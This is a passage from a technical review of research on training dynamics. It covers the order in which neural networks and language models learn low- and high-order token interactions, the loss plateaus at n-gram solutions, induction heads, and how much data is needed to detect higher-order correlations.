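| −1 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 0 | −3.15 | 0 | 1 |

If hidden inputs are set to 0, the two definitions agree, since two inputs and the predicted token make three tokens. If they are set to −1, hiding x2 changes nothing because x2 is already −1, so the three-token interaction looks like an effect of x1 alone. Ren's group uses average values or special mask vectors, which are closest to the first row, but a network's response to an artificial vector doesn't necessarily represent a missing word.

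More fundamentally, the order of a clone describes a distribution of texts, while Harsanyi interactions describe a network, including any patterns in it that have nothing to do with language. An untrained network can therefore have many high-order Harsanyi interactions.

### Removal first, then growth

Before training, the networks that the Shanghai group studied had mostly medium-order interactions. This follows if their outputs on different masked inputs behave like unrelated random numbers. An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so it is typically 2^(k/2) times as large as the noise in one output. A ten-word input also has many more sets of five or six words than sets of one or nine. Multiplying the typical size by the number of sets gives a total of about 14 times the noise for order one, 1,680 for order six and 32 for order ten.

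Zhang and colleagues found that training then went through two phases. In the first, medium- and high-order interactions faded and low-order ones grew. In the second, the networks learned interactions of gradually increasing order. Shortly after the second phase began, the gap between training and test loss started to widen. The pattern appeared in seven networks that classified images, text or three-dimensional shapes. The language networks in Ren and colleagues' follow-up were versions of BERT learning to label film reviews as positive or negative, and neither study examined language-model pretraining.

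The first phase may partly result from how Ren and colleagues measure it. They divide interaction strengths by a total that they recompute at each stage of training, and their cutoff for a "salient" interaction rises with the size of the network's output. If high-order noise keeps a strength of 1 while low-order interactions grow from 0.1 to 20, the noise's share falls from 91 percent to 5 percent, even though its strength hasn't changed.

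If so, the two accounts of early training are easier to reconcile. The gradient-flow analysis starts from tiny weights, with negligible high-order interactions. The Harsanyi measurements start from random high-order interactions, which dominate only because nothing else is present yet. In both cases, the network learns low-order interactions from the data first.

### The explanation from weight noise

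To explain the second phase, Ren and colleagues assume that a partly trained network still has noise in its weights, and that this noise declines during training. If the noise gives each masked output a variance of σ², an interaction of order k has a variance of 2^k·σ², which is 4σ² for two words and 32σ² for five.

They then ask which interaction strengths would minimize the expected loss under this noise. They treat the interactions of the finished network as the target and average the squared error over all masked versions of the input. Including an interaction adds more to the expected loss when its noise varies more, so the best solution shrinks high-order interactions more than low-order ones.

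The calculation is simple for one interaction on its own. All k of its words are visible in only 1 of every 2^k masked inputs, so the benefit of including it is proportional to 2^(−k), while the cost from noise is proportional to 2^k·σ². The best strength is therefore the final strength multiplied by

1 / (1 + 4^k·σ²)

| Harsanyi order k | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
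| 2 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

As the noise declines, the interactions emerge one order after another, but the orders overlap considerably. This is closer to what happens in real language models than the sharp stages of the four-token experiment. The explanation doesn't depend on attention or any particular arrangement of layers, so it could in principle apply to Mamba and RWKV too.

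Ren and colleagues compared the full solution with real networks, and the predicted distribution over orders matched the measured one well at different points in training. But they chose the noise level, σ², separately for each point to get the best match, and took the final interactions from the finished network. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the distribution at a given noise level, but not when the network will reach that level. They also assume the steady decline in noise that produces the whole sequence. They defend this assumption by pointing out that random starting weights are pure noise and that training gradually replaces them with meaningful ones, but they don't derive it from gradient descent.

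The averaging over masked inputs is a further weakness, because BERT trained on reviews with no words hidden. The averaging contributes one of the two factors of 2^k in 4^k, since hiding words at random usually breaks a high-order interaction. Without the averaging, the multiplier for an isolated interaction would be 1/(1 + 2^k·σ²), which still favours low orders but much less strongly.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

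Later work by the same group suggests that the order of interactions does not rise steadily throughout training. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the interactions that a network had at the end of normal learning from those it had during overfitting. The new interactions were mostly of medium order, with fewer of low or high order. Interactions in an untrained network have the same distribution, so much of what these networks learned late in training looked like noise.

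He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, divide training into three phases instead of two. They trained a second network on the test data and checked which of the original network's interactions it shared. The simple interactions learned early in training were often shared. Interactions from the middle phase were more complex and less often shared, although the test loss was still falling. Interactions from the last phase mostly reflected overfitting. The report gives few experimental details, so it provides limited evidence for this description.

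The closest test on large language models concerns fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a narrower dataset. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families with 3 to 8 billion weights. Within about the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions, mostly high-order, whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled. The remaining interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of them also appeared in a different language model. With further training, new high-order interactions appeared, and their effects again mostly cancelled.

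These models were already pretrained, so their early loss of high-order interactions during fine-tuning isn't just the removal of noise from random initialization. The useful low-order interactions also existed before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows which interactions survive it but can't show which ones the models learned first in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues tend to treat high-order interactions as a sign of overfitting, which fits the clone results poorly. The BERT-style model's loss on the high-order clones kept falling to the end of training. Those clones came from test texts the model hadn't trained on, so at least some of the high-order structure it learned late was real. Zhang and colleagues do say that networks learn both useful and overfitted interactions in the second phase. The balance between the two probably depends on how often the training data repeats, and pretraining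 usually repeats its text much less than training on the small classification datasets in these studies does.

Changing the optimiser may help separate the explanations. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) studies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low even when they shift slightly. If shifts in the weights damage high-order interactions most, as the noise explanation holds, SAM should make a network favour low orders more strongly. But the paper concludes that transformers trained with SAM have a weaker simplicity bias than those trained with gradient descent. However, its theory concerns how evenly a network learns the different directions of the data's covariance, which is a second-order statistic. Training the same BERT-style model with SAM and testing it on the clones would show whether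 the result extends to higher orders.

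## Why does training pause at each order in small experiments but not in real pretraining?

Rende and colleagues' three-layer model, trained on an artificial four-token language, stopped improving for a while after learning the pairs and again after learning the triples. Their GPT-Neo model also learned low-order interactions first, but its loss fell without a pause. Large pretraining runs look more like the GPT-Neo run. A theory of the learning order therefore has to explain why only some networks pause between orders.

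### Counting within a single sequence

The best-studied pauses occur in a task from *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Each training sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. Every chain has a new, randomly drawn table of transition probabilities, usually for a vocabulary of two or three tokens, so the model has to count tokens as it reads. This makes the task a test of in-context learning.

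It can count in two ways. An in-context unigram predictor uses the frequency of each token in the sequence so far. An in-context bigram predictor uses whatever followed the earlier occurrences of the current token. If the current token has occurred N times before and token j came next c times, the bigram predictor gives j a probability of

(c + 1) / (N + k)

where k is the size of the vocabulary. With three tokens and nine earlier occurrences, five of them followed by j, the probability is 6/12, or 0.5.

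The researchers trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on this task. Its loss fell quickly at first, barely changed for a long time, and then fell quickly again. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the model's predictions were closest to those of the in-context unigram predictor during the pause and to those of the bigram predictor after the second drop. When each token depended on the previous two, the model went through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages.

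Counting bigrams takes two layers. The first layer records, at each position, which token came just before. The second layer attends to the positions where that record matches the current token and averages the tokens it finds there. This circuit is called a statistical induction head. In the study, a one-layer transformer never made the second drop, even with ten times as much training.

An in-context bigram involves more than two tokens, despite its name. Suppose sequences contain two kinds of token, and each token repeats the one before it with a probability drawn once per sequence, uniformly between 0 and 1. Over all sequences, the next token repeats the current one half the time, so a bigram table for the whole training set is useless. But if two neighbouring tokens far back in the same sequence were equal, the next token repeats the current one with probability 2/3. That prediction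 depends jointly on the two old neighbours, the current token and the next one, so it is a fourth-order interaction. An ordinary bigram such as "of the" is a second-order interaction, which the direct path from one token to the next can store.

At least in this task, learning in-context unigrams also delays learning bigrams. A model trained only on chains in which every token is equally common in the long run, so that counting single tokens doesn't help predict the next one, reached a low loss much faster, even on ordinary chains. Adding sequences in which only token frequencies mattered slowed learning, although the model still saw just as many of the sequences that teach bigrams.

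### Why the gradient nearly vanishes

Varre and colleagues explain the pauses through the formula for the gradient. For a weight θ, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy loss is

E[ Σ (p_θ(s) − p(s | whole context)) · ∂ log p_θ(s)/∂θ ]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens s, p_θ is the model's prediction and p is the true probability. The first factor is the residual, the error in the prediction. The second is the score, which measures how the log-probability of each token would change if θ changed. (The p_θ part of the residual adds up to zero when multiplied by the score, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Including it makes the formula easier to use.)

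A model can have large residuals and still have no gradient. Suppose its predictions and scores depend only on the last k−1 tokens and on which language the sequence comes from. Then all contexts in one language that end in the same k−1 tokens have the same prediction and the same scores, so their true probabilities affect the gradient only through their average, which is the k-gram probability. If the model predicts exactly that probability, the residuals in each group of contexts average to zero, and the gradient is zero. The model still makes errors that depend on earlier tokens, but no small change in its weights would make it respond to those tokens.

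The three-token toy language shows why the condition on the scores is essential. Its bigram predictor gives x3 = +1 a probability of 0.85 or 0.55, and the residual is −0.1 when x1 and x2 are equal and +0.1 when they differ. If the network already has a weight for the product x1·x2, that weight's score depends on x1. The weight's gradient is −0.1, so it starts to grow and the network doesn't pause. If the coefficient is a product u·v with both factors at zero, changing either factor alone has no effect, so the scores are zero and the bigram predictor is a stationary point. With both factors at 0.001, each gradient is −0.0001, so the point is near-stationary.

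Varre and colleagues show that a transformer can contain such points at every order. They use two layers, with one first-layer head for each earlier token the prediction depends on. Head 1 copies the token one place back, head 2 the token two places back, and so on. The second layer compares these copied histories with the most recent tokens and gives each position an attention score of c times the number of matches, where c sets the scale of the weights. If c is 10, one extra match multiplies a position's attention by about 22,000, so nearly all the attention goes to positions where every token matches. The model averages the tokens at those positions to get the in-context n-gram prediction.

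To turn this n-gram predictor into a k-gram predictor, they switch off the heads that look further back by zeroing each head's value matrix and the second-layer weights that read its output. As with u·v, neither set of weights can affect the prediction while the other is zero. Positions that don't match also contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because the softmax hardly responds to small changes when an attention weight is close to zero.

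The theorem bounds the size of the gradient at these points by two terms. The first comes from the error in estimating probabilities from a finite sequence, and it vanishes as the sequence length T grows. The second comes from attention that leaks to positions without a complete match, and it is of order T·√c·e^(−c), or about 0.00001 for T = 1,000 and c = 20. The gradient therefore reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. The paper gives an exponential rate for the first term, which looks too fast, since the average squared error of an estimated frequency usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/T. The term still vanishes in the limit, but at ordinary sequence lengths the gradient may be larger than the exponential rate suggests.

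In an experiment with 4-gram languages, the test loss paused close to the losses of the lower-order predictors before it reached the 4-gram loss. Varre and colleagues examined how attention changes from one such pause to the next in a trigram experiment with five tokens, sequences of length 32 and two first-layer heads. Both heads began by attending evenly to all earlier tokens. At the next pause, both attended to the previous token. Then one shifted to the token two places back, and the model became a trigram predictor.

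With five tokens there are 25 possible two-token contexts, so each occurs only about 1.2 times in a sequence of 32. The pauses still occur, even though this is far from the limit in which the theorem holds. The conclusion therefore seems to hold beyond the conditions the proof covers, although Varre and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which predictor a transformer computes at finite lengths.

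### Which pauses does training visit?

The theorem identifies fixed points where training would slow down if it reached them. It doesn't show that training will reach them, or in what order, because it describes only the gradient at those points, not the path between them.

There are also many more near-stationary points than pauses. Under certain assumptions, the result extends to predictors that match any subset of the relevant earlier tokens, such as one that matches only the token two places back. Varre and colleagues note that recent tokens are no more important than older ones in randomly generated trigram languages. Yet both of their heads attended to the previous token first. The theorem can't explain why, because it treats the adjacent pair and the pair with a gap the same way.

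Networks can also learn without pausing. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, trained a transformer with two attention layers on in-context n-gram data. According to Varre and colleagues, this method removes the step-by-step learning by starting the heads on different tokens and training the model in three separate phases. The near-stationary points still exist, but training starts away from them.

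### How one attention head breaks away

Two studies from 2026 look at the path training takes. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) uses a language whose rule is the same in every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights. The next token depends on the previous 12, which are split into three groups of four. Each group has its own matrix that turns its tokens into logits, and the matrices differ in magnitude, so some groups affect the next token more than others.

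They trained a transformer with a single attention layer and three heads. At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. To check that the model's predictions changed in the same order, they trained other transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-token model first, then the 8-token model, then the 12-token model.

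In this language, each earlier token contributes separately to the log-odds of the next one, so on the logarithmic scale the model has only pair interactions to learn at every stage. A pause followed by a sudden drop therefore isn't enough to show that a network has moved to a higher order.

The number of stages depended on how much the groups differed in importance. When each group was 1.5 times as important as the next, there were three distinct stages. At 1.3 times, the stages overlapped. When all the groups were equally important, the model learned one first, more or less at random, and then the other two together. The model also reached fewer stages when the training set was smaller.

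Yüksel and colleagues explain the pauses by analyzing gradient flow on a simplified version of the task. Attention that has settled on one position is slow to move. If there are two positions and one receives a share s of the attention, the speed at which s changes contains the factor s²(1 − s)². This factor is about 640 times smaller at s = 0.99 than at s = 0.5.

Small differences between the heads eventually end the pause. One head's value matrix begins to learn the next group's pattern while its attention is still mostly on the first group. The head therefore applies the new pattern to the wrong tokens, which adds errors to the prediction. The other heads cancel these errors by learning the opposite pattern. The original head's attention then moves to the new group, and the cancellation fades. The same opposing patterns appear in the value matrices of a trained transformer, which is good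 evidence that the simplified equations describe the real mechanism.

In these equations, an initial difference of size ε between the heads grows no faster than ε·e^(Ct), for some constant C. The more alike the heads are at the start, the longer they stay similar. When the researchers started the heads with identical weights, the model learned only the first group. Their proofs treat each phase separately and assume idealised starting conditions. They guarantee that the real heads follow the idealised path, but only for a limited time.

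### Two weak slopes out of the unigram pause

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) uses the Markov-chain task with ten possible tokens and simplifies a two-layer transformer to eight adjustable numbers plus the weights for relative position. Two quantities explain most of what happens at the end of the unigram pause. The first, δ, is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and the second, β, is how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the first layer's record matches the current token. An induction head needs both to be large, but at the unigram pause both are close to zero.

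If every sequence had exactly average statistics, β and δ would affect the loss near the pause only through their product. The pause would then be another case of u·v, with no slope for either quantity on its own. It would also be unclear why networks always end up with both positive, when making both negative would lower the loss too. But finite sequences don't have exactly average statistics, and the loss is really

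loss ≈ unigram loss − a·β − b·δ

where a and b are small positive numbers.

δ has a slope because, averaged over random chains, a token is slightly more likely than usual to recur two steps later. In the two-token example above, the next token matches the token before the current one with probability 2/3. Attending to the previous token therefore helps a little, even before the second layer can use the record properly.

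The slope for β is less obvious. If token B usually follows the current token A, then the text leading up to earlier Bs contains slightly more As than other text does. A first layer that averages over all tokens so far passes on a weak signal of this, which the second layer can use.

For sequences of N tokens, Gibson and colleagues find that the two quantities initially grow at the rates

dβ/dt ≈ I·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / (3N) and dδ/dt ≈ 0.08 / (3N)

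where I is a positive constant that depends on the chains. Both rates shrink as sequences get longer, so the pause should lengthen. When only the last token of each sequence counts towards the loss, its length should be roughly proportional to N/log N. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens would make it about 3.3 times as long. The researchers confirmed this relationship in the simplified model and in a transformer without its first MLP.

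They also tested where the slope for δ comes from. After generating each sequence, they replaced its second-to-last token with a random one, which removed the tendency to return after two steps but left the longer-range statistics intact. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to the training time t, but δ now grew in proportion to t². Without a slope of its own, δ can grow only at a rate proportional to β, and because β is proportional to t, δ grows as t². After a tenth of the time δ needs to reach a given value, quadratic growth has covered only 1 percent of the distance, compared with 10 percent for linear growth.

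This analysis agrees with the theorem of Varre and colleagues and completes part of it. Both slopes disappear as sequences become infinitely long, so the gradient vanishes in the limit that the theorem covers. The small terms that disappear in that limit end the pause. Gibson and colleagues calculated these terms only for the step from unigrams to bigrams, with stochastic gradient descent and relative position weights. Other optimisers and ways of encoding position have effects that the theory doesn't cover.

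After the unigram pause, the model doesn't always learn in-context bigrams next. When the training sequences came from a fixed set of fewer than about 94 chains, it memorised the chains instead and used the context to identify which one had generated the sequence. Near 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random seed, and some runs formed an induction head early while others never did. The outcome depends on which circuit becomes useful sooner, and when memorisation was sped up, the model still memorised the chains with about ten times as many of them.

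### Smooth averages from separate steps

The loss in a large pretraining run follows a much smoother curve, which is close to a power law after an initial period. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* whether this curve could be the sum of many separate steps. They did more than 110 pretraining runs on a mixture of web text, books, mathematics and code. The longest run trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The largest models had about 6 billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens each.

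Instead of the average loss, they followed the loss on individual tokens in held-out text, where each token is one particular occurrence in one particular place. For each of them they fitted an S-shaped curve:

loss at step t ≈ final loss + Δ·[1 − σ(λ·(t − τ))]

Here σ is the logistic function, Δ is the total drop, λ is the drop's sharpness and τ is its midpoint, called the token's learning time. A token's drop usually came at a similar time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing isn't just noise.

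Learning times varied widely across tokens. Many tokens were learned early, and the number learned at later times fell off slowly, approximately as a power law. The shape of the drop in each token's loss varied much less. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced every token's drop with the same average shape, keeping only its learning time. Summed over all tokens, these drops still closely matched the rate at which the measured loss fell. On this account, the average loss falls quickly when many tokens are close to their learning times, and it doesn't pause because some tokens always are.

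One experiment trained a transformer on an artificial arithmetic task, where the mix of short and long expressions could be controlled. The model had to give the answer to expressions with 1 to 10 operations, using addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, and only the answer counted towards the loss. The loss on each answer dropped sharply, and the model learned short expressions before long ones. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell smoothly and almost in a straight line, with no power law. So a network can learn easy cases before hard ones, each in a sudden step, without the steps being visible in the average loss.

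Wang and colleagues also measured, for each held-out token, the shortest context that recovered 90 percent of the performance possible with the full context. The average learning time rose steadily with this length, including for tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context. This extends the order seen in Pythia's first 1,000 steps to much longer contexts and much later stages of training.

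However, this is evidence about context length, not interaction order. Predicting a name that depends on a mention 300 tokens earlier may still involve just two tokens. Rare tokens were also learned later than common ones, and code was learned later than any other kind of text. Tokens that need long contexts may be rarer or come more often from code, and the averages don't separate the effect of context length from the effects of token frequency and text type.

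### Why the steps coincide only in small tasks

In the Markov-chain task, the model uses one circuit for every prediction. Once the first layer records previous tokens and the second layer matches them, the model can count bigrams for any pair in any sequence, so all its predictions improve together and the average loss drops sharply. Most corpus statistics don't share a circuit in this way. Learning that "the" often follows "of" doesn't teach a model which word follows "carbonic", so it can learn different pairs at different times.

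The u·v calculation shows roughly how much variation hides the steps. With the same starting weights as before, the time to learn an interaction is inversely proportional to the strength of its gradient. When every pair has the same gradient and every triple has the same slightly weaker one, the learning times of the two orders are clearly separate. They overlap almost completely once the gradients within each order vary by a factor of ten.

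| Interactions | Gradient strength | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pairs | 0.15 | 46 |
| Identical triples | 0.10 | 69 |
| Varied pairs | 0.015 to 0.15 | 46 to 461 |
| Varied triples | 0.01 to 0.10 | 69 to 691 |

In the varied case, the network learns the strongest triples long before the weakest pairs. It still learns pairs earlier than triples on average, but it never finishes the pairs before starting on triples. This fits the gradual refinement of rarer n-grams that Chang and colleagues described in GPT-2. The frequencies of real token pairs vary by much more than a factor of ten.

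The experiments of Yüksel and colleagues suggest the same, since their stages blurred together as the gaps in importance shrank. The choice of optimiser may also contribute, because some optimisers get past near-stationary points more easily than others. But the transformers in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* and in the experiments of Varre and colleagues paused even with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight and is widely used in pretraining.

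### A step for one token is not a pause at an n-gram solution

The results of Wang and colleagues don't show that real models pause at n-gram solutions one token at a time. At a near-stationary point, the gradient almost vanishes for all the network's weights at once. If there are always some tokens in the middle of their drop in loss, this never happens, and the theorem doesn't apply. A weaker version might still hold, in which the weights for one pattern, like u and v, stay near zero until the model starts to learn that pattern. Nobody has derived this for a full language model.

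The fitted curves also don't show what a token's prediction was before and after its drop. On the high plateau before the drop, a token might have close to its unigram probability, its bigram probability or neither, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare either plateau with n-gram predictions. Their formula allows each token only one drop, but in the toy language, a network that learned the orders separately would lower its expected loss on the third token three times. A single S-curve would either fit the largest of these drops or blend them into a gentler slope. The method therefore can't detect the sequence of n-gram stages seen in the small experiments, even if individual tokens go through it.

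The steps may also be less sharp than the examples suggest. Individual token losses are noisy, and the published examples are ones with a strong signal. An S-curve with a small λ can fit a gradual decline as well as a sudden one. The steps average out quickly, too. To predict the loss on whole training samples, Wang and colleagues used smooth power-law curves instead of S-curves.

The best evidence for smooth learning also comes from a later period of training than most of the evidence about n-grams. Pythia moves from unigram to bigram predictions within its first 2 billion tokens, while the power law in the 300-billion-token run begins only after the initial transient. The two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues trained on real text is more informative about the earlier period. It passed near the bigram solution without stopping there, as we would expect of a network that starts learning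 some longer patterns before it has finished learning pairs.

Real language models do have at least one abrupt transition. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* cites a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that both small and large transformers suddenly improve at in-context learning when induction heads form. The same kind of circuit ends the unigram pause in the Markov-chain task. This circuit improves many predictions at once, so its formation remains visible even in a model that learns corpus statistics one pattern at a time.

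## Do higher-order correlations need more data to detect?

Most of the calculations so far use exact averages over the whole language. A real network trains on a finite sample of text, in which some tokens appear correlated by chance. A weak correlation can guide learning only when there is enough text to distinguish it from these chance correlations. If higher-order correlations are usually weaker, or spread over more combinations of tokens, a network will need more text to learn them, whatever its architecture.

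### How many examples a correlation needs

Suppose tokens are +1 or −1, as in the toy language, and the product of some of them averages c. In P independent examples, the measured average typically misses the true one by about 1/√P. The correlation stands out from this noise when c > 1/√P, or

P > 1/c²

Halving the strength of a correlation therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. In the toy language, the pair term of 0.3 needs about 11 examples and the triple term of 0.2 needs 25. With that many examples, the signal only equals the noise, and making it twice the noise takes four times as many.

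This rule doesn't depend on the number of tokens in the product. A product of three ±1 tokens is itself +1 or −1, so its average is no noisier than the average of a product of two. A three-token correlation therefore needs no more examples to detect than an equally strong two-token correlation, provided the learner knows which three tokens to measure.

Having to search for the triple only slightly increases the number of examples needed. Among N averages of pure noise, each taken over P examples, the largest is about √(2·ln N / P), and a real correlation has to exceed it. A predicted token with 127 tokens before it forms 127 possible pairs and 8,001 possible triples, but searching all the triples takes only about 1.9 times as many examples as searching all the pairs. However, gradient descent doesn't test every triple this way.

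The amount of data needed grows much faster when a model has to learn each context separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a bigram model has 50,000 contexts, a trigram model has 2.5 billion and a 4-gram model has 125 trillion. Pythia's training run of roughly 300 billion tokens provides an average of 6 million examples per bigram context, 120 per trigram context and 0.002 per 4-gram context. Real text is much less evenly distributed, since most combinations never occur and a few are very common, but a model still can't learn long contexts by counting each one.

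### A grammar with known correlations

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, worked out how much data a network needs for text whose correlations they could calculate. The text comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial grammars that generate each sentence as a tree:

1. Draw a hidden symbol for the top of the tree from a list of v symbols.
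2. Replace it with a string of s symbols from the next level, which has its own list of v. Every symbol has m equally likely replacement strings, called synonyms.
3. Repeat for L levels. The symbols at the bottom are the tokens, so a sentence has s^L of them.

The replacement rules are drawn at random and then kept fixed. No two symbols share a replacement string, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols. The network has to predict the last token of each sentence from all the tokens before it.

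When s is 2, the last token shares a parent with the token before it, a grandparent with the two before that and a great-grandparent with the four before those. The level ℓ of two tokens is the height of their nearest common ancestor. Cagnetta and Wyart find that the typical correlation between two tokens is

C_ℓ ≈ √[(1 − m/v^(s−1)) / (v³·m^(2ℓ−1))]

Each extra level divides the correlation by m, because it adds another random choice of rule on both branches. The sampling noise is the same at every level. A given pair of tokens has a frequency of about 1/v², and in P sentences the error in that frequency is about 1/√(v²·P). Setting the correlation equal to the noise gives

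P_ℓ ≈ v·m^(2ℓ−1)

apart from a factor of 1/(1 − m/v^(s−1)), which is close to 1 when m is small.

A network that counted whole strings would need far more data, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and Wyart argue that a deep network can avoid counting whole strings. Synonyms stand for the same hidden symbol, so they all have the same correlation with the last token. The network can use that correlation to group them, then treat each group as a single symbol and repeat the process one level up.

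To group synonyms, the network needs the joint frequency of s context tokens and the last token, which is a third-order moment when s is 2. Detecting this moment takes no more data than detecting a pair correlation at the same level, because using a string instead of a single token reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor. In this grammar, therefore, correlations across greater distances in the tree need more data, but adding tokens to the statistic does not by itself increase the amount needed.

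In experiments, three-layer transformers trained on grammars with v = 32 and m = 8 improved in steps, at roughly the predicted training set sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context, the loss fell in only as many steps as the remaining tokens allowed. They acknowledge that they have not proved that networks trained by gradient descent must follow the predicted thresholds.

### When each level costs less

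*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower data requirement, v·m^(ℓ+1), for diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise from it. Less data can be enough when a network recognises synonyms everywhere after learning them in one place. It can then compare a token with distant hidden symbols, which correlate with it more strongly than distant strings of tokens do. Each further level multiplies the data needed by m instead of m².

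The table compares the two rules with the number of different strings of 2^ℓ tokens, for v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2. It leaves out the constant factor.

| Level ℓ | Earlier tokens used | v·m^(ℓ+1) | v·m^(2ℓ−1) | Different strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 7 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 15 | 16,384 | 262,144 | about 17 billion |

The formula gives 256 for level 1, but Favero and colleagues treat this bottom level as an exception. No hidden symbols lie below it, so the network only has to learn the v·m = 64 valid pairs. The two rules therefore differ only from level 3 onwards.

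Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, tested which networks need less data when they predict only the last token. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, improved at the rate that v·m^(ℓ+1) implies. Transformers needed more data, improving at the rate that v·m^(2ℓ−1) implies. A third network had the convolutional network's local connections but separate weights for each position. It matched the convolutional network for the first two steps and then slowed to the transformer's rate, which is consistent with the table.

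The rule that requires more data doesn't hold for transformers in general. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict every token in the sentence, as ordinary language models do, using new sentences at every step. The loss on the last token went through the expected plateaus in order. When they varied m from 6 to 10, the learning times were consistent with m^(ℓ+1) above the bottom level. A likely reason is that every position gives the network a prediction to learn from, so it can learn synonyms from strong, nearby correlations throughout the sentence.

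These networks also build internal representations that mirror the hidden tree. Favero and colleagues cite *How transformers learn structured data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) among the studies that found this in transformers trained on artificial grammars.

### Does real text behave this way?

Correlations in natural language also weaken with distance, although language has no fixed tree. Cagnetta and Wyart measured correlations between characters in Shakespeare's plays and in Wikipedia articles. In Shakespeare, the correlation between two characters t places apart fell roughly as t^(−1.4). Sampling noise falls as P^(−1/2), where P is the number of examples, so the number needed to detect correlations at distance t should grow as t^2.8. Doubling the usable context would therefore take about seven times as much data.

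They trained transformers on different amounts of text with different context lengths. With a short context, the loss stopped improving beyond a certain training set size, and that size grew with the context length as predicted. After they rescaled the axes using the exponent of 2.8, the curves for different context lengths coincided. This is good evidence that the detectable correlations limit how much context a network can use. But these correlations are all between two characters, so the result is about the distance between characters and doesn't test interaction order.

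Favero and colleagues found a similar progression in a diffusion language model with about 165 million weights, trained on OpenWebText. After 100 million tokens, its output was almost random. After 1 billion, it put words together correctly over short stretches but didn't produce coherent sentences. The correlations between tokens in the generated text also extended over longer distances as training continued. The model went through the corpus only once, though, so training on more data also meant taking more gradient steps.

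### Searching for a direction in many dimensions

In another line of theory, interaction order matters more because the network has to find the signal. Each input has d coordinates, and the data differ from pure noise only along one unknown direction. A second-order signal increases the variance in that direction. A fourth-order signal leaves the variance unchanged but alters the shape of the distribution, as measured by the fourth cumulant.

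Consider one artificial neuron with weights of fixed total length. Its overlap α is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the hidden direction, so it is 1 when the neuron has found the direction exactly. With random starting weights, α is typically about 1/√d. For a signal in the k-th cumulant, one gradient step changes α on average by an amount proportional to

η·α^(k−1)

where η is the learning rate. With d = 100, the starting overlap is about 0.1. The average push is then proportional to 0.1 for a second-order signal and 0.001 for a fourth-order one.

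Two conditions determine how many examples are needed. Each step uses one new example, which also pushes α randomly up or down by about η. After n steps these random pushes add up to about η·√n, which must stay below the starting overlap of about 1/√d. For a fourth-order signal, the average pushes must also add up to something comparable with α, so n·η·α³ > α, or n·η > d. Together, these conditions give n > d³. A second-order signal makes α grow exponentially, so the second condition becomes n·η > log d, and the result is n > d·(log d)².

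Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, prove this kind of result for a simple diffusion model with one weight vector. Learning pairwise structure takes a number of examples nearly linear in the dimension d, while learning the fourth cumulant takes at least about d³ examples if the two signals are independent. Going from 100 to 200 dimensions multiplies the number of examples needed by about 2.6 for pairwise structure and by 8 for the fourth cumulant.

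Part of this gap comes from the training method rather than from a lack of information in the data. Bardone and colleagues cite results suggesting that other efficient algorithms could find the fourth-order direction from about d² examples. When d is 100, that is on the order of 10,000 examples instead of 1 million.

The theory also predicts a longer delay than real networks show. Bardone and colleagues trained a standard diffusion network on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on Gaussian copies with the same means and covariances. Its losses on the photographs and the copies were equal for only about the first 1,000 steps. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, so d² is about 1 million and d³ about 1 billion. The researchers say even the d² rule wouldn't fully explain how soon the losses separated. They suggest that the theory isolates higher-order structure more completely than natural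 data does.

### How learning pairs can speed up triples

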